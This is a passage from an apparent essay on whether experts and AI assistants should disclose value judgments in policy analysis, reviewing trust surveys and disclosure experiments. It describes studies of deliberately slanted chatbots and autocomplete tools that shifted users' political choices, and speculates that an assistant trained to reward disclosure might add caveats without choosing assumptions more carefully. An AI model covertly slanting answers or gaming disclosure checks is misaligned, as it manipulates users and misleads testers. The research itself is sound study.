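Moore (2018) replies that experts often distrust the public without good reason. In a 1961 survey, 90 percent of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would not tell the patient, partly because of unsubstantiated fears of suicide. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as paternalistic. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, thinks the argument looks weak when applied to journalism, where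 much of the public hears about research.

Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, defends the more limited claim that openness about values isn't enough to create warranted trust, but together with other measures does better than hiding them. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* accepts that John's worry is legitimate but objects on democratic grounds that experts who conceal value judgments take decisions away from elected policymakers. *Lying increases trust in science* agrees that openness about bad news can reduce trust, but proposes teaching people that science is fallible instead of protecting their false picture of it.

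Some evidence counts against John's premise. *Developing Measures of Public Perceptions of Values in Science* found no correlation between believing that science should be value-free and trusting science in general. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes a 2023 survey in which 84 percent of Americans were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information, yet 70 percent thought scientists would not publish a finding that hurt the organisation running the study. Many people evidently suspect bias and trust scientists anyway. Neither study tested how people who believe in value-free science react when they come across a particular value judgment, so John could still be right about them.

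In policy analysis, his argument applies best to factual claims. Some readers may wrongly dismiss the claim that a pollutant kills people if an answer describes the judgments behind it. The argument has little force for the choice of discount rate. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends partly on what the reader values, so hiding that choice doesn't protect a true belief.

### Slanted assistants and warnings

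In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI system's hidden political slant affects people's decisions. They had 299 Republicans and Democrats play a mayor dividing money among four services. Each person chose an allocation, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then chose again. Nobody knew which version they had. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points, when the assistant's politics were opposed to the participant's.

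| Service | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The three versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about an equitable society. A bill summary can also slant readers' views through what it emphasises.

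About 54 percent of people given a slanted version recognised the bias, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed less affected in a few comparisons. Both results are weak evidence because the groups were small, and Fisher and colleagues could not assign awareness or knowledge at random.

In a newer study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI tool that suggested slanted text, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026). Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards meaningfully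 reduced the shift.

Warnings about bias can reduce an assistant's influence even when it argues for a view most experts hold. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the view most academic economists hold. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw its chief executive pictured with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. They also wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

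The two studies may differ on warnings because a partisan accusation gives people a reason to resist, while suggested text offers no explicit argument to resist. Either way, a general warning of bias doesn't help a reader separate a good argument from a slanted one. A specific disclosure might do better, because someone who learns that an estimate leaves out foreign benefits can change that assumption and keep the rest of the analysis.

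Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in the budget and writing experiments, but ordinary summaries can also affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which chatbot summaries changed the sentiment of 26.5 percent of product reviews, although nobody had told the model to be biased. Customers were 32 percent more likely to buy after reading a summary than after reading the original review. The study tested product purchases, which differ from policy choices.

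### Disclosure as an excuse

Disclosure could also make the analysis itself worse if people who admit a bias feel free to act on it. The best-known evidence is "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Students guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the students didn't know about this incentive and $24 if they did. The students discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

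Advisers may have felt the warning excused them, or exaggerated because they expected the students to discount their advice. But disclosure can also discourage bias. In "Nothing to Declare" (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it.

Agencies and staffers could respond to either incentive. An agency might be more likely to choose an extreme assumption if it can point critics to a table of alternatives. There is less reason to expect an assistant to feel excused by disclosure, but training that rewards disclosure could still teach it to add a sentence about the discount rate without choosing the rate more carefully. A tester can check by asking for the same estimate with and without an instruction to disclose assumptions. If the instruction makes the assistant choose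 more one-sided assumptions, disclosure has a harmful effect that testers would not see by counting stated assumptions.

### From human experts to assistants

The findings on numerical ranges, scientists' values and conflicts of interest come from human experts and institutions. The findings on ranges probably carry over best to AI, because they mostly concern how people read numbers. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) offers some support. It describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert.

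The findings on personal values are harder to apply to assistants. Readers learn something about a person's motives when Dr. Spence expresses a preference for economic growth, whereas an assistant's report that an agency counted only US residents describes a calculation. Readers may still care who made the assistant, as the experiment with ChatGPT's chief executive suggests.

None of these experiments tests whether people read the assumptions in an assistant's answer and use them. Evidence from online shopping is discouraging. "Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?" (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. A discount rate in the same sentence as the result is much harder to miss than a separate document, but readers may notice it without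 using it. In the budget experiment, 48 percent of participants asked for the assistant's opinion and only 20 percent asked for facts, so many users may want a recommendation more than the information they need to reach their own conclusion.

An experiment could test this with the invented rule. Participants would first say whether a US regulation should count benefits to people abroad. Half would then read only that the rule gains $460 million, while the others would also read that it loses $320 million if only US residents count. If disclosure works, support for the rule should fall mainly among people who read the second version and had said that benefits abroad should not count. Average trust in the estimate might also fall, but that would not mean the disclosure had failed.
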